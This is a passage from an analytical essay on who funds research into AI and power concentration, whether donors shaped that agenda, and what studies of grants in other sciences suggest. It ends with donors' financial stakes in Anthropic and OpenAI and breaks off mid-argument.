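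The traditions disagree more sharply about open models. Humanity AI gives priority to projects that use them, because communities can then run and change the software themselves. The Future of Life Institute doubts that open models do much to disperse power, and many safety researchers worry about misuse. The disagreement depends partly on how dangerous the models are. A community group has a strong claim to control the program that assigns school places, but a much weaker claim to control a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

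### Shared recipients and shared campaigns

Within the labour and civil rights tradition, the same organisations often receive money from several funders. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, have grants from both Humanity AI and McGovern. The Pulitzer Center names six institutional funders of its AI reporting network, but one is Humanity AI and three others (MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network) are members of it. As with Moskovitz's money, counting funders makes the support look more independent than it is. AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society account for $7.5 million (42%) of the $18 million in itemised Humanity AI awards, if the whole AI Civics grant is counted as Data & Society's.

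The two traditions overlap less. The Institute for Security and Technology received $400,000 from McGovern for work on the risks of language models, as well as its share of the Future of Life Institute's award for the antitrust framework. One of the Pulitzer Center's new fellows is a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose AI reporting the Future of Life Institute also funds. A newsroom can therefore take money from both a critic of "extinction narratives" and one of the best-known organisations warning about extinction.

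However, two funders that support the same institution may be funding unrelated work. Brown University received money from both McGovern and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, but McGovern's grant was for the care of newborn babies and the Fairness Track's was for an AI governance laboratory. The AI & Democracy Foundation, the Fairness evaluators' main choice among groups that study power, appears in neither McGovern's list nor the itemised Humanity AI awards.

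Safety funders outside that track are also interested in fairness. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3.6 million for applicants who had flagged their work for fairness alone, twice what the Fairness evaluators directed in total, so other evaluators must have directed at least half of that money.

The two traditions work together more visibly in campaigns. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Two other signatories, the Center for Humane Technology and CivAI, were on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list of groups that could use more money. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations, and its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people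 to control their own data.

Signing a declaration commits an organisation to very little. The coalition also plans to coordinate policy, which will be harder. A union may accept powerful AI if its members keep their jobs and share the profits, while Pause AI wants companies to stop building it.

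## Whether the money came before or after the ideas

Researchers were writing about structural AI risk at least five years before the first known public call for work on AI and power. But the best-known papers on the subject came out in 2025, after the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute had offered money for such work. Several people have also both written on the subject and worked for funders, so publication dates alone aren't enough to establish who influenced whom.

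### The sequence of events

Kulveit and colleagues trace their ideas back well before 2019, the year of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow route to catastrophe in which evolutionary competition erodes people's core values. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI workers might multiply until humans could no longer afford basic necessities. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe in which machine learning gets better at achieving what people can measure, at the expense of what they actually want.

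Andrew Critch's earlier work came closest to the papers of 2025. In 2020, he and David Krueger urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting. In 2023, he and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are quicker. Eventually the companies no longer need people as workers or customers, and have no commercial reason to protect people.

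| Date | Ideas | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk; Christiano on slow catastrophe | |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger on interacting AI systems | |
| 2021 | | Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2023 | Critch and Russell on the production web | |
| 2024 | | The Freedom and Fairness tracks; the Future of Life Institute's $4 million call |
| January to April 2025 | *Gradual Disempowerment*, *The Intelligence Curse* and *AI-Enabled Coups* | |
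| 2025 round | | The Survival and Flourishing Fund raises its grant to ACS Research from $64,000 to $706,000 |
| Late 2025 | Hadshar announces the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration | |
| 2026 | | Longview's call on extreme power concentration |

Gaps of a few months in this table don't mean much, because long papers and funding calls both take months to prepare. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, may have been under way before the Future of Life Institute opened its call in the summer of 2024.

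### Who paid the authors

In one of the first papers on structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so an AI developer helped support the paper.

*Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors with seven affiliations, including universities in Prague, Montreal and Toronto, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the British public funder ARIA. One private donor would have struggled to commission a paper from such a mixed group. The closest private grant on record is the $64,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave ACS, the Prague group, in 2024. That would cover a $100,000 salary for about eight months, and no public record connects it to this paper.

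*AI-Enabled Coups* has a closer connection to a funder. Davidson, its lead author, lists earlier jobs at the UK AI Security Institute and at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest donor in AI safety. According to Berger, Davidson left Open Philanthropy in 2025, and the paper came out in April of that year. Unless he and his co-authors wrote it in under four months, he had probably begun thinking about coups before he left. If so, Open Philanthropy may have paid for some of the early thinking through his salary, without making a grant on the subject.

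Drago and Laine name no funder for *The Intelligence Curse*. Hadshar, a co-author of the coups paper, wrote the power concentration profile for 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving.

### Did donors set the agenda?

If donors chose the questions, money for a subject should have come before the papers on it and gone to the people who wrote them. The early papers don't fit this pattern, because they appeared before anyone had announced a programme on AI and power. The 2025 papers did follow the 2024 calls, but none of them matches any of the nine publicly described projects in the Future of Life Institute's round. One of those awards went to Mila, the Montreal institute where Krueger works, but it was for simulating AI-powered manipulation.

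Donors can also set an agenda by doing research themselves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls joining a new team at Open Philanthropy in 2019 that examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. He summarises the team's early hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team produced influential work, such as Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. But none of the four hypotheses is specifically about who would control AI. Critch, Krueger and Russell developed their account of structural risk during the same years, which suggests that the biggest donor's agenda didn't prevent other work, though it may have affected how much appeared.

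### Did researchers persuade donors?

If this account is right, funding should come after publications, and funders should borrow concepts from them. Longview's 2026 call fits well, because its three mechanisms closely match the risk factors that *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) had already described.

Some money also came after *Gradual Disempowerment*. Manifund lists $100,000 for a feature film about the subject from two regrantors (people given a budget to donate at their own discretion). One of them, Gavin Leech, gave $97,000.

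Davidson and colleagues seem to have had potential funders in mind. When they announced their report on coups, they called the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected, and importance and neglectedness are two of the main things effective altruist funders look for. They also presented their argument as a variation on one those funders already accepted, with only one step changed. In the usual takeover story, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power because it wants power for itself, whereas in their version it seizes power for a small group that controls it.

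Forethought's staff also give donors more general advice. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses why wealthy people should consider delegating much of their giving. Forethought raises money from donors, so it has an interest in how they respond. But its research plans go well beyond the work requested in the calls on power. In its appeal for donations, it proposed work on governing outer space and on making deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a takeover.

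Papers from 2025 could not have persuaded funders in 2024, so persuasion can't explain all of the funding. Earlier papers might have persuaded them, but the order of events doesn't show that anyone at the Future of Life Institute had read those papers.

### One small community

The third possibility is that authors and funders talked to each other all along. If so, the same names should appear among both the authors and the funders, and it should often be unclear whether the money or the idea came first.

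Many people have ties to both the funders and the research. Critch helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, and Lightcone Commons cites its work with him as part of the background to its own platform. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked at ARIA, which later contributed to the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call. On Forethought's donation page, Carlsmith says he is especially excited about the coups report, whose lead author is his former colleague. The Future of Life Institute, which had issued its own funding call on power in 2024, gave Davidson at least an hour of publicity in its July 2025 podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*.

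Acknowledgements are weaker evidence than they look. When Hadshar announced the power concentration profile, she thanked nine people, including Davidson, two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. *Gradual Disempowerment* thanks seven people by name. Only Owen Cotton-Barratt is on both lists. If both lists had been drawn at random from a field of 40 people, they would share 7 × 9 ÷ 40, or about 1.6, names on average. The overlap may show only that few people knew enough to comment.

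The small-community account seems the most plausible for the 2025 papers. It is also the hardest to disprove, because nobody records most conversations and the account allows either money or ideas to come first. It implies that outsiders should have trouble getting grants, but the Future of Life Institute made awards to a nuclear-risk magazine and a Californian news organisation. The account therefore probably describes the theoretical papers better than it describes all the work on AI and power.

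### What evaluators, grantmakers and researchers report

Zvi Mowshowitz was an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, when it gave away $9.6 million. He is not an effective altruist and disagrees deeply with the movement. The fund has no formal connection to effective altruism, but he found that most of the money went to groups with explicit effective altruist branding. He praised the other evaluators' honesty and effort. He thought the bias toward these groups came from shared assumptions and reputations, and from having too little time to investigate applicants the evaluators didn't know.

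He advised applicants to ask for a lot of money, fit into an existing cause area and get to know insiders without creating a conflict of interest. He joked that a group could promise AI policy papers that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma a lot, and evaluators would accept that this probably did something. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, is a standard model of structural risk. Some structural research was therefore easy to fund in 2021 if it took a familiar form, but a study of how culture might drift away from human interests would have been harder to explain.

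The advice to ask for a lot of money followed from how the software valued grants. By default, the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use. Suppose an evaluator stops when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. A laboratory that could use $1 million then gets $500,000, while a historian who could use $100,000 gets $50,000, which may not be enough to finish a book. Evaluators could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't bend it enough. The fund planned to let them draw other shapes.

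Mowshowitz was well placed to see what persuaded evaluators in that round. He knew much less about researchers who had never applied.

Chen, the founder of Manifund, sees the field mainly from the grantmaking side. He wrote his open questions for a strategy summit in October 2026, collected comments from about five people, and published them the next month for Funding Strategy Week, an EA Forum event. His first question was how likely a crash in the value of AI companies is. The questions are useful evidence about what worries people who allocate money, but a handful of well-connected commenters can't tell us much about what applicants leave out of their proposals.

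In another discussion that month, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked what had gone wrong at the Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried gave away money in 2022. Chen thought the fund's major errors were missing good projects rather than supporting bad ones. If that is also true of today's funders, their published grant lists leave out their most important mistakes.

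A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving writes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that one colleague funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The grantmaker also argues that a new grantmaker often opens up a whole area instead of just choosing slightly better projects in existing ones. Grantmakers see why people apply and may hear about their other options, but they can't observe what applicants would have done without the grant. The grantmaker was also encouraging readers to value grantmaking jobs.

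Researchers also complain that funders influence how ambitious their work is. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wrote that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He considered listing people who had taken risks on ambitious projects that failed, but decided against it because he was uncomfortable choosing whom to include. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that he couldn't judge the claim without examples. He was glad that some ambitious work had happened, but thought that research explaining how AI models work internally had probably harmed the field by drawing people away from better projects. A funder who seems timid to a rejected applicant may therefore have reasonably judged that the work wouldn't succeed.

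Braun was writing about AI safety in general. None of these witnesses describes dropping a study of power because a funder disliked it. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since anyone who did so would have good reason not to say it.

### Influence that leaves no record

The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names secret, partly to stop people from changing their behaviour around them. Chen respects the reasoning but suspects the secrecy didn't really work. Young has heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors anyway. His evidence is second-hand, but the policy shows that the fund took the problem seriously. Manifund names its regrantors, which makes favouritism easier to spot but also lets applicants know whom to please.

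Young would like journalists to investigate the big funders and suggested that they apply to Lightcone Commons, though a journalist who did so would rely on a funder for the money to investigate funders.

Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year between them, the average is $17 million to $33 million each. Grantmakers also introduce researchers to each other, write memos about priorities and bring grantees together to discuss what matters most. Someone who never receives a grant may choose a subject because of one of these conversations.

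There are so few grantmakers that one person's beliefs can exclude a whole subject from funding. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026) estimates that ruthless, unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be catastrophic, while the field's other problems together carry an existential risk in the low tens of per cent. The strategy therefore concentrates on superintelligence.

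This conclusion depends on how much weight a funder gives to neglectedness. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on a problem removes the same share of its danger. The value of adding one person is then proportional to *p*/*n*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *n* is the number of people already working on the problem. If the chance of an AI takeover is 95% and 1,000 people work on preventing it, *p*/*n* is 0.00095. If the chance of catastrophe from power concentration is 20% and 30 people work on it, *p*/*n* is 0.0067, or seven times as much. Work on AI takeover would still be the better choice if work on power concentration were less than a seventh as effective, which is quite possible for a subject with so few agreed methods. A grantmaker could defend either choice, and rejected applicants usually wouldn't learn the reasoning.

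Funders also share advisers and evaluators. Coefficient Giving's staff advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked readers of LessWrong, an audience it already knew, to suggest evaluators for 2026, including people with expertise in breaking up concentrations of power. It also asked them which other networks to search, in order to reach beyond its usual contacts.

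A preference for measurable results affects which parts of a subject grow. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They also want basic research into what it would mean for a whole society of people and AI systems to serve human interests. A funder can check within a year whether a team has built an index of corporate decisions, but would struggle to tell whether a philosopher had made progress on that basic research. Christiano's worry about pursuing whatever is measurable also applies to grants. Forethought told potential donors that it wanted to make sure its research "leads to action (and quickly)". It may sincerely want that, but many donors also like to hear it.

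Some projects never reach a funder. Robert Long had ideas for research on whether AI systems might be conscious, but wasn't sure whether to ask for the desk and AI model access he needed. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a regrantor paid for five weeks of his time so he could do the research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund naturally chooses success stories to tell. Still, if nobody had made Long that small offer, the loss to the field would not have appeared in any list of rejected applications.

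Career advice can increase the effect. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that grants largely pay for its work and for most of the organisations on its job board. A graduate who looks there for a career mostly sees subjects that a grantmaker has already approved.

### Were people and questions scarcer than money?

Many grantmakers would reply that there is little structural research because too few people know how to do it, and that donors would have funded more. Mowshowitz's experience in 2021 supports this. He thought that any one evaluator, given the whole $9.6 million, would have returned a substantial part of it because there weren't enough worthwhile places to spend it. Muehlhauser made a similar complaint about missing applications four years later.

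Clear research questions were scarce too. While writing her profile, Hadshar found surprisingly little analysis of how anyone could erode the public's ability to understand events, how serious this would be or how to prevent it, and she thought that little probably existed. A reader of her announcement predicted "rough going" for the first 50 people in the field, because so much of the work would be deciding what to study.

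There is also evidence that money was short. By 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was publishing a list of further grants its evaluators would have recommended with a larger budget. The Mozilla Foundation's crowded programme on AI and democracy suggests that many people wanted to work on the subject, although it funded tools rather than studies of coups.

Mowshowitz described a shortage only of good projects that the evaluators knew about and could easily understand. He also thought organisations applied too rarely. A fund with more varied evaluators, or more time, might have found more projects with the same money.

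A real shortage of researchers can also be partly the result of donors' earlier funding decisions. It takes years to train a political scientist in AI, and few students will start if they see no jobs at the end. Coefficient Giving's early support for MATS, for example, helped produce some of the technical researchers whom funders can hire now. If nobody had paid for that training, technical safety might have looked as short of talent in 2026 as research on power did.

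Grantmakers are also scarce, which is why Coefficient Giving closed its governance call to free staff time for finding founders. Staff who look for people to fill gaps start with the gaps they have noticed. A shortage of grantmakers therefore gives the few there are more say over research, even if they would prefer less.

Longview's 2026 round could help distinguish between these explanations if Longview publishes how many proposals it received and how many good ones it couldn't afford to fund. Many good proposals left unfunded would suggest that a lack of money had been limiting research on the subject. If Longview had money left over, the shortage of researchers would look more important, although its preference for projects that finish within 18 months would have deterred some researchers.

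## What studies of other sciences show about grants and research questions

Grants can change what scientists study, but getting specialists to change topic is expensive. In American health research, even a small change of topic takes about four times the usual expected funding. In Sweden, researchers who applied to a foundation's calls moved slightly towards the requested subjects, whether or not they won funding. Both results come from large, well-funded fields, so they need some adjustment before being applied to research on AI and power.

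### Why a match between grants and topics proves little

Funders look for people who already know a subject, and researchers apply to funders who will like their plans. Grants and research topics would therefore match even if the money had not changed what anyone chose to study.

A good comparison needs a record of what people studied both before and after the grant. It also needs a similar group who didn't get the money, ideally rejected applicants.

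Economists then compare how much each group changed, a method called difference in differences. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how closely someone's papers match a funding call. Winners rise from 50 to 60, and rejected applicants rise from 42 to 52. The winners end up 8 points ahead, but both groups rose by 10, so the grant apparently made no difference. This assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant.

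### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. Scientists can usually propose almost anything to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, but it sometimes sets money aside for a particular subject. Myers studied who applied to 453 of these targeted calls from 2006 to 2009.

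He measured how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier publications, using software that gives more weight to rare topics, so two papers on the same unusual virus count as more alike than two that both mention cells.

Competition complicates the estimate. A call with more money attracts more rivals, which puts some people off, so scientists can look less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore predicted the number of rivals for each call first, then estimated each scientist's probability of applying:

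Pr(apply) = *α* + *σS* + *φP* + *δn* + *ε*

Here *S* is the similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier work, *P* is the money on offer, *n* is the expected number of rivals, and *ε* covers everything else. Comparing *σ* with *φ* shows how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity. In his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding makes up for roughly 1% less similarity.

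At that rate, expected funding has to increase fourfold to move a scientist by one standard deviation. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* shows how small such a move is, using the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The virologist might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. An early abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

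Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A funder could quadruple expected funding by making the grant four times as large, or by raising the chance of winning from 10% to 40%. The NIH's targeted grants were larger than its ordinary ones, and applicants were more likely to win them.

Some of the cost of changing topic comes from equipment, which in biomedicine often costs more than $100,000 apiece. A political scientist who starts studying coups has to spend far less on equipment. But specialised knowledge and personal taste also keep researchers on their current topics. A competition lawyer with ten years' experience may not want to start again on secretly loyal AI models. It's probably cheaper to offer her a question that uses what she already knows, as the Future of Life Institute did when it funded the framework on antitrust and national security.

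NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds. Scientists may have avoided some of those subjects for good reasons, so funders might be able to pay less than he estimated for an average change of topic. Coefficient Giving also starts from gaps when it searches for founders, so it may have to pay the higher amount he estimated.

### Rejected applicants changed too

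*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) uses records of both rejected and successful applicants. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent nonprofit, gave Mancuso and Broström details of 21 calls it ran between 2011 and 2018 on subjects such as cybersecurity and materials for energy. The calls drew 1,234 applications from 931 people, and 152 won.

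Mancuso and Broström also found scientists in Sweden who worked in the same fields but hadn't applied. They matched people on seniority, publication record and how closely their earlier work resembled the call, then followed everyone from five years before the call to five years after. A language-processing program compared the titles and abstracts of their papers with the text of the call.

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call, in standard deviations |
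|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016 (not statistically significant) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a change of 0.123 standard deviations would move an average researcher from about the 50th percentile to the 55th. The winners and the rejected applicants published similar numbers of papers overall, so the winners weren't publishing more on the subject simply because they published more in total.

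Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives people ideas and contacts that they keep after a rejection. If so, rejected applicants would account for roughly 88% of the change, since the foundation rejected 88% of applications. The wording of a funder's call could then matter more than its choice of winners.

Another possible explanation is that researchers who were already turning towards a subject were more likely to apply. In that case, neither the call nor the money had much effect on what they studied. Mancuso and Broström's study, since published as *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), found no sign of a shift towards the subject before the calls opened, but it may have missed work that was still unfinished, since papers can take years to appear.

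The Swedish finding of no difference between winners and rejected applicants probably wouldn't hold for research on AI and power. A Swedish engineer who lost one competition could try other funders, but a researcher rejected by the Future of Life Institute in 2024 had no other public call on power concentration to enter until Longview's in 2026. Still, the Swedish result is a reason to study what the institute's rejected applicants did next, since its list of suggested topics might have influenced them too.

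*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who had grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with similar scientists outside the grant programmes. After funding, the grant winners' work moved closer to the subject of the grant than the other group's did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that deliberately recruits scientists from other fields, and smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls for proposals.

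This result doesn't contradict the Swedish study, because the comparison group wasn't made up of rejected applicants, who might have moved towards energy even without ARPA-E's money. But it is encouraging for Longview's grants to people changing career, and for Coefficient Giving's global health call, which also sought newcomers.

### When the sponsor has something to hide

Tobacco companies influenced research partly by funding good science on a different question. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the tobacco industry with large technology companies, describes how cigarette makers moved funding from research on the health effects of smoking to research on the basic biology of cancer. A scientist could accept such a grant, do honest work and still help the companies, because someone else's study of smoking went unfunded. The companies also worked with politicians to stop public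 money from reaching one of their critics.

Much of the evidence on company strategies comes from internal documents released in legal settlements, as the health researcher Lisa Bero explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they can't show what each scientist would have studied otherwise.

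Bero and her colleagues had earlier reviewed 36 studies of industry's influence on research agendas. In 19 of them, researchers compared the topics of industry-funded and other work and found that companies favoured subjects related to things they could sell. Most such comparisons have the selection problem described above, because a company can hire people who are already interested in its questions.

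A foundation with no product to protect has less reason to distract anyone. It can still leave a similar gap by accident, because a list of grants for sound research on model security doesn't show that nobody funded a study of ownership.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

In the 1930s the US government paid for little university science, which makes the period a closer parallel to research on AI and power than modern medicine is. The mathematician Warren Weaver took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme in 1932. He wanted biologists to use the methods of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he called the resulting field "molecular biology". The foundation paid for instruments such as ultracentrifuges, which separate molecules by spinning them very fast, and for Linus Pauling's research on proteins. The historian Lily Kay estimated that the foundation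 spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

The foundation did not pay for an institute that the biochemist Joseph Needham and his allies wanted to set up in Cambridge. They hoped to use mathematics, physics and chemistry to explain how organisms get their shape. Their plan fitted Weaver's general aims, but it was more theoretical than most of what he funded.

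Historians disagree about how much the foundation mattered. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that others had exaggerated its role. In her view, it mostly carried existing techniques from physics into biology and missed more original ideas, including Needham's. Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) is more sympathetic to the foundation's officers and describes them as developing programmes together with scientists. Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) attributes more power to the foundation. She connected its support for molecular biology with its leaders' hopes, shared by some of the scientists, of understanding and controlling human behaviour.

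We can't know how molecular biology would have developed without Warren Weaver, but some version of it would probably have emerged, because X-ray methods and protein chemistry were already improving. The Rockefeller Foundation's influence is easier to see in which version grew first, and in the fact that Joseph Needham's proposed institute never opened. A few funders could similarly affect whether research on AI and power begins with audits of AI models or with studies of how institutions decay.

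### Where donors would have more influence, and where less

Research on AI and power is funded more like the humanities than the natural sciences. According to AEI's *How a few foundations shape academic culture*, the NIH had a budget of $48 billion and spent as much every three days as the federal arts and humanities agencies together spent in a year. Government therefore sets most priorities in the natural sciences, while private foundations lead in the humanities. AI safety funding is about as concentrated as if two or three equal funders supplied it all, so a rejected researcher has few other funders to apply to.

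The field is also small enough for a funder to change it by bringing in a few newcomers. Myers's results suggest that this is cheaper than persuading established researchers to change topic, particularly if the newcomers are students who haven't specialised yet. A funder's early choices of whom to support may also last, since *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (2024) found that funders tend to keep supporting an organisation once they start. It also found that funders with one recipient in common often share others.

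On the other hand, a professor with a permanent job can write about coups without a grant, and theoretical work needs little money. According to an older estimate in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, philanthropy supplied almost 30% of annual research funds at leading American universities, so most of the money came from other sources. Donors have less influence over researchers at such universities than over someone at a small institute that depends on two grants. General support also weakens a donor's control over the choice of questions, unless the recipient expects to lose the next grant for choosing questions the donor dislikes.

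Donors probably influence who enters this field much more than they influence what its established researchers think. Researchers' complaints about funding incentives are consistent with this, but none of the studies above tested it in AI research.

### Should private donors choose public questions?

The philosopher Rob Reich objects that large foundations have power over public matters without having to answer to the public. A company that makes bad products loses customers, and a government that makes bad decisions can lose an election, but a foundation with an endowment can make bad grants for decades. Reich quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called foundations "completely irresponsible" for this reason.

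Tax relief strengthens the objection. Suppose a donor gives a foundation $1 million that would have been taxed at 35%, and deducts the gift. The government loses $350,000 that voters could have had a say in spending.

In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, Reich writes: "Foundations are plutocratic. We should not pretend otherwise." He doesn't conclude that they should close, and describes two ways they could still serve democratic ends. They can support a wider range of public goods than a government that follows majority opinion. They can also pay for "discovery", meaning experiments that may take a long time to work. Companies avoid these experiments because they need profits, and politicians avoid them because they need results before the next election.

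*Money, Power, and Constraint* argues that the charge that foundations are unaccountable relies too much on formal rules. Like foundations, federal judges don't face elections, yet public opinion still affects the Supreme Court. Foundations may likewise care about their reputations and their peers' opinions. This argument is weaker in a small field such as AI safety, where many of the people best placed to criticise a funder also hope for its money.

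*The Power and Influence of Grantors*, another response to Reich, accepts that foundations can protect minority views and run experiments that voters and shareholders would be too impatient to support. Research on structural AI risk seems a good example, because no company profits from showing that it has too much power, and a government may not want to pay for research on how its own leaders could stage a coup.

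However, Reich's defence depends on how foundations use their freedom. The argument from variety depends on there being many funders with different views, and there is little variety in a field where most of the money passes through one grantmaker. The argument from discovery depends on funders being patient, which Stanford PACS also emphasises in its summary of Reich's position. Yet the usual grants in Longview's and the Future of Life Institute's calls on power concentration were shorter than a four-year term in government.

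## Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Researchers who study power concentration could recommend limits on both companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz have still paid for a lot of work that investigates or criticises AI companies, though little of it is about who owns those companies. There is stronger evidence that many donors would lose money at the same time if AI shares fell than that they have held back research that was inconvenient for them.

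### What the donors own

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, an early funding round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*. The page gives rough estimates of $2–6 billion or more for his stake and $3–10 billion or more for his total wealth. If they are about right, Anthropic shares make up roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of his fortune.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved Anthropic shares worth $500 million into a nonprofit, according to Longterm Wiki. Their spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally, but the couple haven't disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They can no longer profit personally from a rise in Anthropic's share price, but a rise would presumably leave the nonprofit with more to give away, so they still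 have a charitable reason to want the company to do well.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, also has personal ties to AI companies. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has since joined Anthropic.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so it could change how the company behaves without funding research on it. Manifund estimates the foundation's AI safety grants for 2026 at $250 million, about 0.2% of the value of its stake.

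Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". In October the company also pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

### Pledged, transferred and spent

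The value of a pledge made in shares changes with the share price. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, put Anthropic's pledge at $48 billion, or 5% of the $965 billion at which investors had valued the company in May. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November and reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion and the pledge $75 billion.

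| Donor | Holding or pledge | Transferred so far | Given so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, $75bn at the listing price | Anthropic owns the fund outright | No grants named in the announcement |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity, $112bn at the listing price | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, about $130bn | Already owns the shares | Was finalising over $130m for AI resilience in June 2026 |
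| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic shares reported at $500m | All $500m, to an undisclosed nonprofit | Over $4bn to all causes by November 2025 |
| Tallinn | Anthropic shares guessed at $2–6bn or more | No figure | $51m to all causes in 2024 |

The last column covers money from any source, so it doesn't show that any donor has sold AI shares to fund grants. The figure for Moskovitz and Tuna comes from *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025), which reported that more than $600 million of it was given out in 2025.

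According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company's pledge was subject to stockholders' approval. The fund is a limited liability company, which lets it pay people directly as well as give to charities. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

The fund will also grow faster than the company if the board uses its discretion. The board can add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. If the baseline is $1 trillion, the fund starts with $50 billion. If the company's value then rises by 50% and the board adds the 2%, the fund holds 7% of $1.5 trillion, or $105 billion, which is more than double its starting value.

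Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also become important donors. Pollard reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, their gifts may take years to reach a researcher, because some will go into donor-advised funds, which have no payout deadline under American law. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) found that four of the largest sponsors of these funds held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted in 2025.

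### The conflict-of-interest argument

The argument that these donors have a conflict of interest rests on three premises:

1. Research on power concentration may recommend limits that would make AI companies less valuable.
2. The donors' wealth depends on those companies.
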